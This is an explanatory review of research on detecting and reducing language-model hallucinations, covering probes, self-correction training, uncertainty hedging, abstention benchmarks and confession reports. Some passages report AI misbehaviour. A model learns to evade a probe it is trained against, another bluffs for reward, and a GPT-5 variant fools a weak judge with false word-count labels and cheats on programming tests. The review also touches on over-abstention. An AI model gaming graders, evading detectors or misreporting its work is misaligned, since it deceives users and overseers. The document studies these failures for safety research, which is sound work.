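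Obeso and colleagues also used probes to make models abstain. If any token's score passed 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with something like "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers would fall from about 549 to 95 and right answers from 212 to 96. Users would avoid about four wrong answers for each right one lost, but they would lose more than half of the right answers. The researchers consider this impractical for ordinary use.

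Probes also miss some kinds of error. A sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty but be wrong about how the senator voted, even though neither entity is false. The labelling process sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes can catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues did not design them for this. They also did not train the probes to catch answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

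A probe trained on one model usually works on another model's text too. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and found that AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from the others. The probes therefore seem to detect something about the text, and not just the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. An outsider could also check a closed chatbot's answers by running them through an open model, though this requires an extra run. It would probably work less well on a stronger chatbot, which may have learned facts that the open model hasn't.

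### Neural probes and simpler measures

A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of numbers. On the long answers in their main test, AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95. On trivia, precision rose from 12% to 39%. Other results were mixed, and on a second set of long answers recall fell from 58% to 8%. AUC and accuracy are also identical in every row of their results table, although they are different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong. Their evidence that neural probes are better is therefore weak.

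Simpler methods may be good enough for short answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested probes on seven small models (up to 7 billion parameters) using 500 trivia questions. On the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer detected errors better than a probe did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B). Roy and colleagues had far fewer training examples than Obeso and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. But Obeso and colleagues also found that entropy slightly beat a linear probe on trivia for their smaller Llama model.

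Roy and colleagues then tried to use the probe to correct errors by steering, which means shifting the model's hidden state along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. They tested six strengths on each of the seven models, and none of the wrong answers became right. They changed only one layer at one point in the text, so a broader intervention might do better, although a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer.

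### Training Gemma to correct itself

Probes can also score corrections that the model writes itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They work at Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models.

Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to prompts that Obeso and colleagues had compiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from these answers and checked each one twice with web search. It labelled 65% of the claims supported and 23% not supported. The other 12% were unclear, including those where the two checks disagreed. The average answer had 65 claims, 15 of which Gemini labelled not supported.

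In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block a merger of the two companies, but in 2019. The system handles a claim like this in four steps.

1. A localisation probe finds the claim. For each token, it estimates whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before it.
2. A classification probe reads the activity across the whole claim and estimates the chance that it is false. The system flags any claim with a score of at least 0.7.
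3. The model gets a separate prompt, which says that a "student" wrote the text and that a grader has questioned the claim. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short continuation to go after the claim. In this case, it wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should double-check. Gemini counted that as a successful retraction. A correction would have supplied the right year.
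4. During training, further probes score the continuation. One estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding another, and the other estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right detail.

Before training, Gemma handled false claims poorly. It maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of its corrections worked, compared with 69% of its retractions. Retracting is easier because the model can withdraw a false detail without knowing the right one.

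If both actions earned the same reward, the model could do well by retracting everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore made retractions worth less:

reward for a correction = correction score

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (retraction score − λ).

The penalty λ starts at zero and grows when retractions make up more than 40% of the total, which pushes the model back towards corrections. (Limits keep the probe's part of the reward between 0.1 and 0.95 before scaling.) If λ is 0.1, a retraction that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so a correction that scores 0.6 would receive more and one that scores 0.4 would receive less. The model therefore gets the most reward by correcting a claim when it can probably give the right answer and retracting it otherwise.

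The frozen original Gemma also judges each continuation's style. An unreadable one earns −0.2 and a vague one usually earns nothing. At each of 360 training steps, the model wrote 32 continuations for each of about 1,000 flagged claims, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored above the average for their claim. (Developers can also reward hedged wording without using probes.)

This method needs a probe that can tell the model's own attempts apart. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a similar design to train a model that writes practice tasks, found that an accurate, calibrated probe was not enough. A probe can classify test examples well and still give almost the same score to everything the model currently writes, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

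The training record shows why the penalty on retractions mattered. Of the false claims that the system caught, the model successfully retracted 50% and corrected under 3% after 60 steps. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The total was about the same (53% and 52%), so the last 300 steps mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

Probe scores were also much cheaper than search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps cost $3,818, while having Gemini check every continuation with a web search would have cost at least $344,064, or about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the original labels, which would have cost very roughly $60,000 at the same price per search. With the labels included, search would have cost five to six times as much as the probe for a single training run, though a developer could reuse the labels in later runs.

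### The 58% reduction

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts and report a 58% reduction in hallucinations. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 continuations. The software took the most common action, such as "retract", and used the highest-scoring continuation of that kind. The published averages show where the reduction came from:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction (points) |
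|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with its continuations inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 |

With the trained model alone, a user would get only the 10 points. This gain is something of a bonus, because the training rewarded the model for handling flagged claims, not for making its initial answers more accurate.

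The largest part, 35 points, comes from placing the corrections and retractions in the running text. The model then continues from the amended version, so it is less likely to build on the error. Having earlier corrections in the text may also make it more careful in general.

The last 13 points come from the repairs. On average, the system fixed or retracted 3.1 false claims per answer and altered 0.9 correct ones, for a net gain of 2.2. A retraction counts as much as a fix, although the false claim stays in the answer with the retraction after it.

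Prasad and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered. In the next table, every version except the full system wrote one continuation per flagged claim, and some entries are calculated from the published averages.

| System | Trained model | Effect on later text | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 32 attempts | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |
| One attempt | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
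| One attempt, nothing inserted | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Original Gemma with the same probes, text inserted | 0 | about 25 | about 6 | about 31% |

Over half of the improvement therefore required no reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's web article of the same title, the original model's effect on later text was 24.9 points, although few of its corrections were right. Interrupting a model at doubtful points seems to help even when the model handles the interruption badly. Training added about 26 more points, and the 32 attempts added only one or two.

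A simpler training method worked less well. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions, which cut hallucinations by 39% with the text inserted and by about 10% without it. They tested this in only one run.

The probes were also better for selecting corrections than Gemma's written ratings. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts by the original model resolved 34% of the false claims the system had caught, while using Gemma's ratings to choose among the same attempts resolved 22%. A single attempt resolved 17%. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained the model on Gemma's ratings, and it hallucinated more.

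### The system on 100 false claims

Suppose the trained model writes 100 false claims with the full system running. At the rates in the test, this would happen:

| Outcome | False claims |
|---|---|
| Caught and fixed | 12 |
| Caught and retracted | 20 |
| Caught but mishandled | 24 |
| Missed | 44 |

With 56% recall, the system would flag 56 of every 100 doubtful claims. Its precision is 85%, so it would also flag about 10 sound claims. It would properly handle only 32 of these 66 flagged claims, or slightly under half.

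A bad correction can mislead readers further. In one answer, the model invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real Supreme Court case on taxing dividends, then retracted too much by saying that the case itself did not seem to exist. In another, it retracted false details about the Fugees' earlier names but also cast doubt on where the band had formed, which it had got right.

The trained model would also give up nearly all of the 10 sound claims. Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the sound claims that the system wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained almost none. The reward probably explains this, because maintaining a claim earned nothing even when the claim was true, while a readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1.

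This matters more for an accurate model. About 28% of the original Gemma's claims were false in this test, which used prompts designed to draw out many details. The full system flagged roughly 2% of sound claims. Suppose a better model makes 1,000 claims, 30 of them false, and the probes work equally well on it. The system would catch about 17 of the false claims and repair 10, but it would also alter about 18 sound ones. The repairs do more harm than good once fewer than about 5% of claims are false, although the effect on later text might still make the system worthwhile. Rewarding the model for maintaining true claims would be an obvious improvement.

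### Usefulness of the answers

A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims overall, but the trained model made about as many as the original, averaging 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1. False claims fell by more than the total did, so the number of other claims rose slightly, from about 46 to 50. Some of these other claims may come from the corrections.

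Scores on ten standard benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests may not be very sensitive, since the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from differences in prompts and in how the software extracts and scores answers.

They also had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is practically a tie.

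However, the comparison doesn't show how much readers would like the system that achieved 58%, because the answers in it had no corrections inserted. That system interrupts its answers about six times on average, often with "actually, let me check that". This is misleading because the model has no search tool and checks nothing, so readers who take the phrase literally may trust the next sentence more than they should. Goodfire has put selected answers from before and after training in a public viewer, but nobody has yet tested them on readers.

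The inserted text can also derail an answer. In one example, the model was describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. It corrected one detail but later wrote that it was not familiar with the case at all, then kept describing the case and retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers. They expect that a stronger model, trained with corrections already in its text, would avoid it.

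### Limits of the grading

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes will learn to reward it, the model will learn to write it, and Gemini will count it as a success in the final grading. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 random examples by hand, which should have caught gross errors, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

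Gemini is also sometimes lenient about what counts as a fix. The model had cited a 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." on cancer cells, then wrote in its correction that no such study existed and that the link was generally understood from numerous studies. Gemini marked this as fixed. The new text may be true, but it replaces an invented source with unnamed studies that a reader can't easily check.

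The method also requires access to the model's internals. Developers can build it into their own chatbots, and anyone can use it with an open model such as Gemma, but users of a closed chatbot can't. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that these users could run an open model's probes over the finished answer, but this would only flag doubtful claims. Most of the 58% depends on inserting text while the model is still writing.

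### The risk of teaching evasion

A probe that works well as a detector may stop working once a model trains against it. A model rewarded for scoring well on the probe could learn to do so without becoming more truthful. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) calls this a central concern about such training. It cites a study by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or better evasion, depending on the set-up.

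Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes measure the copy's activity. The model in training can improve its score only by changing what it writes, because the probes don't measure its own hidden states during training.

The results suggest that this worked. Without inserted text, the classification probe caught about 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, so training did not make them harder to detect. The corrections selected by the scoring probes resolved about 55% of the caught claims, whether the researchers ran those probes on the frozen copy or the trained model. Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations, but calls this "only a first data point".

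Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide some indirect support. They trained small models with rewards that sometimes favored bluffing. On one logic task, a model learned to give the false verdict that earned reward, but a linear probe fitted before training could still read the truth from the model's internal activity. However, the reward did not depend on the probe, so hiding the truth from it would not have earned the model more reward.

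A frozen copy doesn't prevent every kind of evasion. The model could still learn phrases that make a bad correction score well on the copy. The grades Gemini gave improved during training, which is evidence against this, but the same phrases might also raise its grades, since the probes learned from its labels. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might eventually make evasion easier than honest correction. Grades from people, or from a model that had no part in the labelling, would be a better test.

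## Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty

Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma for repairing false claims it had already written. Developers can also try to prevent such claims, without needing a probe. They can score answers so that a model does better by admitting uncertainty than by guessing, or train the model on answers that already contain suitable hedges.

### A penalty for wrong answers

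Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Developers want high scores, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

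Kalai and colleagues propose penalising confident errors more than abstentions, as some exams do. One way is to choose a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then on average answering earns

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Answering helps the score when this is above zero, or when p > (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t). Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. The model therefore scores best if it answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

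With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 points under plain grading but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points under the new rule.

| Chance of being right | Plain grading | With the penalty (t = 0.75) | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Abstain |

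Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the hard factual questions that Obeso and colleagues also used:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51, so both would do worse than a model that never answered. The comparison illustrates how scoring only accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't test whether penalizing wrong answers would reduce guessing, because the two models differ in many other ways.

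The penalty can also teach a model to abstain too much. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. With a threshold of 0.75, answering 100 questions earns 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 points, and abstaining on all of them earns zero. Reinforcement learning with this reward would push the model towards never answering, which would lose 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. The rule works well only if the model has some idea which of its answers are doubtful.

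The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer could be. A mistake in a pub quiz does little harm, but a wrong drug dose could do a great deal, so a single threshold would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. A developer could state the penalty for a wrong answer with each question and train the model to adjust its threshold.

Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to change, because they expect a few extra tests of uncertainty to have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. Changing those tests might not be enough, since the people who rate answers for training also tend to give lower ratings to hedged answers.

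### Hedges from repeated answers

A model that must either answer or abstain can't present a guess as 60% likely to be right, even though such a guess may be useful to a reader who knows how doubtful it is. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to attach a suitable hedge to their answers. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, trains a model to imitate hedged versions of its own answers, without a reward or an answer key.

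The researchers first ask the model each question ten times. They then measure its confidence in each answer much as Liu and Cohan did, by the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. Next, they look up a matching hedge on a nine-step scale from "impossible" to "certain", which they took from research on how people interpret such words. In this invented example, the question is who directed a film:

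| Answer | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 6 | 5 of 9 (56%) | Likely |
| Jones | 3 | 2 of 9 (22%) | Unlikely |
| Brown | 1 | 0 of 9 (0%) | Impossible |

In one version of the method, another language model works the hedge into the sentence, as in "It is likely that Smith directed the film." In a version that takes less compute, software adds "It is likely" after the answer. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on all ten hedged answers. Because the training text contains each answer as often as the model gave it, the model should learn to add hedges without changing the answers themselves.

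Eikema and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Producing the training data for both versions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning each model took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor.

They tested the models on 932 other PopQA questions. GPT-5 estimated how certain each answer sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked it against repeated answers to measure the model's own confidence. The faithfulness of an answer with a single claim is

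faithfulness = 1 − |how certain it sounds − the model's confidence|.

If a model sounds completely certain (1) about an answer but its confidence is 0.4, the faithfulness score is 0.4. The researchers averaged the scores within each of ten confidence bands and then averaged the bands, so that the most common confidence level would not dominate. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording matches its confidence when that confidence is high but greatly overstates it when it is low.

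| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Training models to hedge within their sentences worked much better than asking them to express uncertainty. The larger OLMo model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, so it had not just learned which PopQA topics to hedge on. Liu and colleagues found that models' ordinary certainty markers transferred poorly. The trained hedges transferred better, probably because training gave each phrase a fixed meaning.

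GPT-5 seems to have been a reasonable judge. Its certainty ratings for 100 answers correlated at 0.92 with the researchers' own, and it correctly judged 92 of 100 possible contradictions.

Accuracy fell slightly. For the larger OLMo model with hedges in the sentence, it dropped from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. The losses are larger, at 3 to 7 points, when the comparison is with the same model prompted to express uncertainty.

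However, these figures don't reflect a serious problem with the wording of the answers. The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Smith directed the film" would count as right if Smith did direct it. On PopQA, 54% of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible".

When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model replies that it is unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley, which hardly answers the question. When a model gives a different name each time, it evidently doesn't know the answer, but that isn't evidence that any particular name is impossible. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would be more useful and more honest. The researchers also tried a scale that starts at "highly improbable", and faithfulness was slightly higher (0.80), so the method doesn't depend on the extreme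 wording. A developer could replace the lowest hedges with abstentions. The model would then decline to answer more than half of the PopQA questions, which seems reasonable when it gets fewer than a quarter of them right.

Training also caused some over-hedging. After training, 94 of the larger OLMo model's 932 answers were less faithful, and the biggest drops came on questions where the model was confident but its new wording expressed too little confidence. A version that gave its confidence as a number never stated more than 80%. Over-hedging also hurts users, because readers reject some right answers when they see a hedge.

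### From single answers to long ones

At least 98% of the answers in Eikema and colleagues' training data contained only one claim, so one hedge per answer was enough. A longer answer might need "certainly" for one claim and "possibly" for another.

In the earlier paper *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024), Band and colleagues also started from repeated answers, according to Eikema and colleagues, and had a language model summarise them. They then trained a model, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so that the hedge on each claim would reflect how often such claims are true.

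Band and colleagues therefore aimed for calibration, while Eikema and colleagues aimed to match the model's own confidence. Suppose a model answers each question about minor historical battles the same way every time, but half of its answers are wrong. Faithful uncertainty tuning would teach it to sound certain about all of them. Calibration training could teach it to hedge on that subject, but would require the correct answers. Eikema and colleagues also object that calibration training can replace the model's original beliefs with new ones. That matters if the goal is to learn what a model believes, but most users would presumably rather know whether its claims are true.

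In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also aim for calibration, but they leave the model unchanged and rewrite its finished answers. The process has four steps when they use their most effective measure of confidence.

1. The model answers the question 20 times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the system keeps an answer from the largest group. If that group contains 12 of the 20, the model's confidence is 60%.
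2. A formula corrects this confidence, using questions with known answers:

   corrected confidence = σ(w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) + b).

Here c is the original confidence, w and b are constants fitted to the known answers, and σ is the function that Obeso and colleagues' probes use to produce a probability. If w is 1 and b is −1, a confidence of 60% becomes about 36%.
3. The system searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that sound closest to 36% confident. The list records a range of interpretations for each phrase because readers disagree about what it means.
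4. A language model rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three question sets. On average, the gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45% to 59%. When they fitted the correction to one question set and used it on another, the gap shrank by 30% to 62%. When they gave the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list, it preserved the content just as well, but its wording matched the intended confidence less closely.

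These gains may not fully carry over to human readers. Three small language models rated the phrases on the list, and the same three judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. If they all misread a phrase the same way, the system would use it on the wrong occasions and the test would not reveal the mistake. Yeh and colleagues did compare the three models' ratings with human ratings on a separate benchmark, which makes this less of a worry.

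Their system also assigns one level of confidence to a whole response, and they tested it on multiple-choice, reading and short-answer questions. To handle a long answer, it would have to split the text into claims and estimate confidence in each one. Band and colleagues' training suits long answers better, although it requires access to the model. Rewriting would work on a closed chatbot, but it would require generating 20 answers to every question.

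### Accuracy and hallucination rates of current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes its test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model can't search the web and is prompted to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, "25" is partly right if the correct figure for a fuel's energy content is 24.8.

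The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, not the share of all answers that are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. About 12% of its answers are therefore wrong. Those are 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

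The next table gives results from the current version of the test, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The rates for the two GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | Second to Fable 5.2 | 59% |
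| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | Lower than Astra | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Between 45% and about 66% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | At most about 66% | 4% |

The accuracy figures for Gemini are estimates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model with an accuracy of at least 45%, so Carbon's own accuracy must be at least 45%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, at 67, 65 and 64, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a hallucination rate of about 4%, neither can have an accuracy much above 66%.

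Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, while Carbon gives between 45 and 66 right answers and about two wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, as the penalty rule does with a threshold of 0.5. Carbon would overtake it at a threshold between a little over 0.5 and about 0.8, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

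Two earlier Claude models show the same trade-off with more precise figures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 65.4% accuracy and a 63.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5, and 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level. With a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5 would have scored higher, at −0.6 against −4.2.

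But a lower hallucination rate doesn't always cost accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cut this to 51% with no loss of accuracy. Astra is a different model, so it may simply know more or be better at recognising what it doesn't know. (These September results come from an earlier version of the test. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.)

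### Good judgement or excessive abstention

A model can get a low hallucination rate by recognising which answers it doesn't know, or by declining questions that it could have answered. The published figures can't always distinguish between the two. In this invented example, two models each face 100 questions:

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | 5 | 5 |
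| Abstained | 45 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 10% |
| Right answers if it had to answer the other 45 | 3 | 36 |

Model A was right to abstain because almost all of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Model B abstained on 45 questions, of which it would have answered 36 correctly and nine incorrectly. Even with a penalty of three points per error, answering them would have raised its score by 36 − 9 × 3 = 9 points. Yet both models have the same accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. Carbon's accuracy could be lower than Fable 5.2's because it can answer fewer questions correctly, because it abstains on questions it could answer correctly, or both.

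Researchers can check whether abstaining loses more right answers than it avoids wrong ones by making a model answer the questions it had declined. Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results with and without the option to abstain, and found that it did. The SimpleQA results look much better for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini did, with two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. If the two models know about the same amount, gpt-5-thinking-mini lost very few right answers by abstaining.

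Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model this small probably knows few of the answers, so it could get a rate of 1% by declining almost everything. Declining may still be good judgement. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. But a user gains little from a refusal, whether or not it reflects good judgement.

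A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, or about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, or about 49 wrong answers and 39 right ones. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers in total, but ignoring partly right answers, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

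The net score counts both right and wrong answers, but it can overrate a model that refuses every question. Such a model would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 37 in 2025, because only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

The test also gives no credit for hedging. The grader marks a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so "possibly 28.0" counts as a hallucination just as "definitely 28.0" does. A model trained to hedge by Eikema and colleagues' method would lose a point for every wrong guess, however clearly it expressed its doubt. To do well, it would have to withhold its doubtful answers, although a reader might have found some of them useful.

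## Asking a model for a separate report on its own answer

A model can state its doubts in a separate text instead of in its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of the company's leading models. The researchers trained it to answer as usual and then, on request, to write a "confession" that reports where the answer fell short.

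### How a confession works

After the model has answered, the software sends it a system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user. The message asks for a report with three parts:

1. the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

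In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. According to the model's private reasoning, exact counts would be hard and it should approximate them. The model then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but not all of the labels matched the real counts. These labels are confidence signatures because they suggest that someone counted the words. According to the confession, the letter described the sport but did not follow the word counts.

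During training, the answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, meaning whether it lists every instruction, gives an accurate analysis and covers all the uncertainties. The confession's score never affects the answer's reward.

Suppose an answer containing a guess earns 0.8 points. If admitting the guess lowered that score by 0.3, the model would learn not to admit it. If the answer and the confession are scored separately, the model keeps the 0.8 and earns more for admitting the guess. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and on ordinary tasks the rest of the time.

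Even with separate rewards, training the reports can still affect the answers, because both kinds of training change the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off while the model answers. Training the adapter therefore can't make the answers worse.

### Two reports on a guessed figure

In this invented example, a user asks how many people visited a small-town museum in 2019 and wants a figure only if the model knows it. The model replies, "The museum had 148,000 visitors in 2019." It has no information about this museum and has guessed from the size of similar ones.

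| Part of the report | Useful report | Empty report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Give the number of visitors in 2019; give no figure unless it is known | Answer the question clearly |
| Were they met? | The second was not: 148,000 is a guess based on similar museums | Yes |
| Uncertainties | The true figure could be far higher or lower | Figures can vary between sources |

The empty report contains no obvious falsehood, but it omits the instruction that the answer didn't follow, and the one uncertainty it lists could apply to almost any answer containing a number. The useful report identifies the doubtful figure and where it came from, so a reader knows what to look up.

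### Why honesty might earn more

The judge that scores the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who worked on the experiment, argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be the easier way to score well.

They imagine a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests properly and a 50% chance of tricking them, so cheating earns more on average. In its confession, the model does better to admit cheating if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, even if the judge would accept a false denial half the time. The judge probably will accept a true admission that often, because the model can show how it cheated and the judge has only one thing to check.

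OpenAI tested this by having a weaker model judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks involved word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels like those in the chef's letter. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

This is good evidence for faults that are easy to verify once somebody points them out. Guessed facts are harder to verify. A judge without the museum's attendance figure can't tell that 148,000 is wrong, so it might accept the empty report 95% of the time. If it accepted the useful report only 90% of the time, perhaps because it found no proof of guessing, the empty report would get more reward. The argument of Barak and colleagues would then be a reason to expect dishonest reports.

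### Results of the stress tests

According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the researchers gave the trained model 12 tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The tests covered instructions, attempts to get round safety rules, factual accuracy and an impossible programming task. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reports that the rate was nearly 90% in some tests of cheating.

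OpenAI's headline figure is 4.4%, the average share of answers across the tests in which the model misbehaved without confessing. The total includes good answers, so this does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its failures. If a model misbehaved in 5% of all its answers, and did so without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers, it would have failed to confess 88% of its failures.

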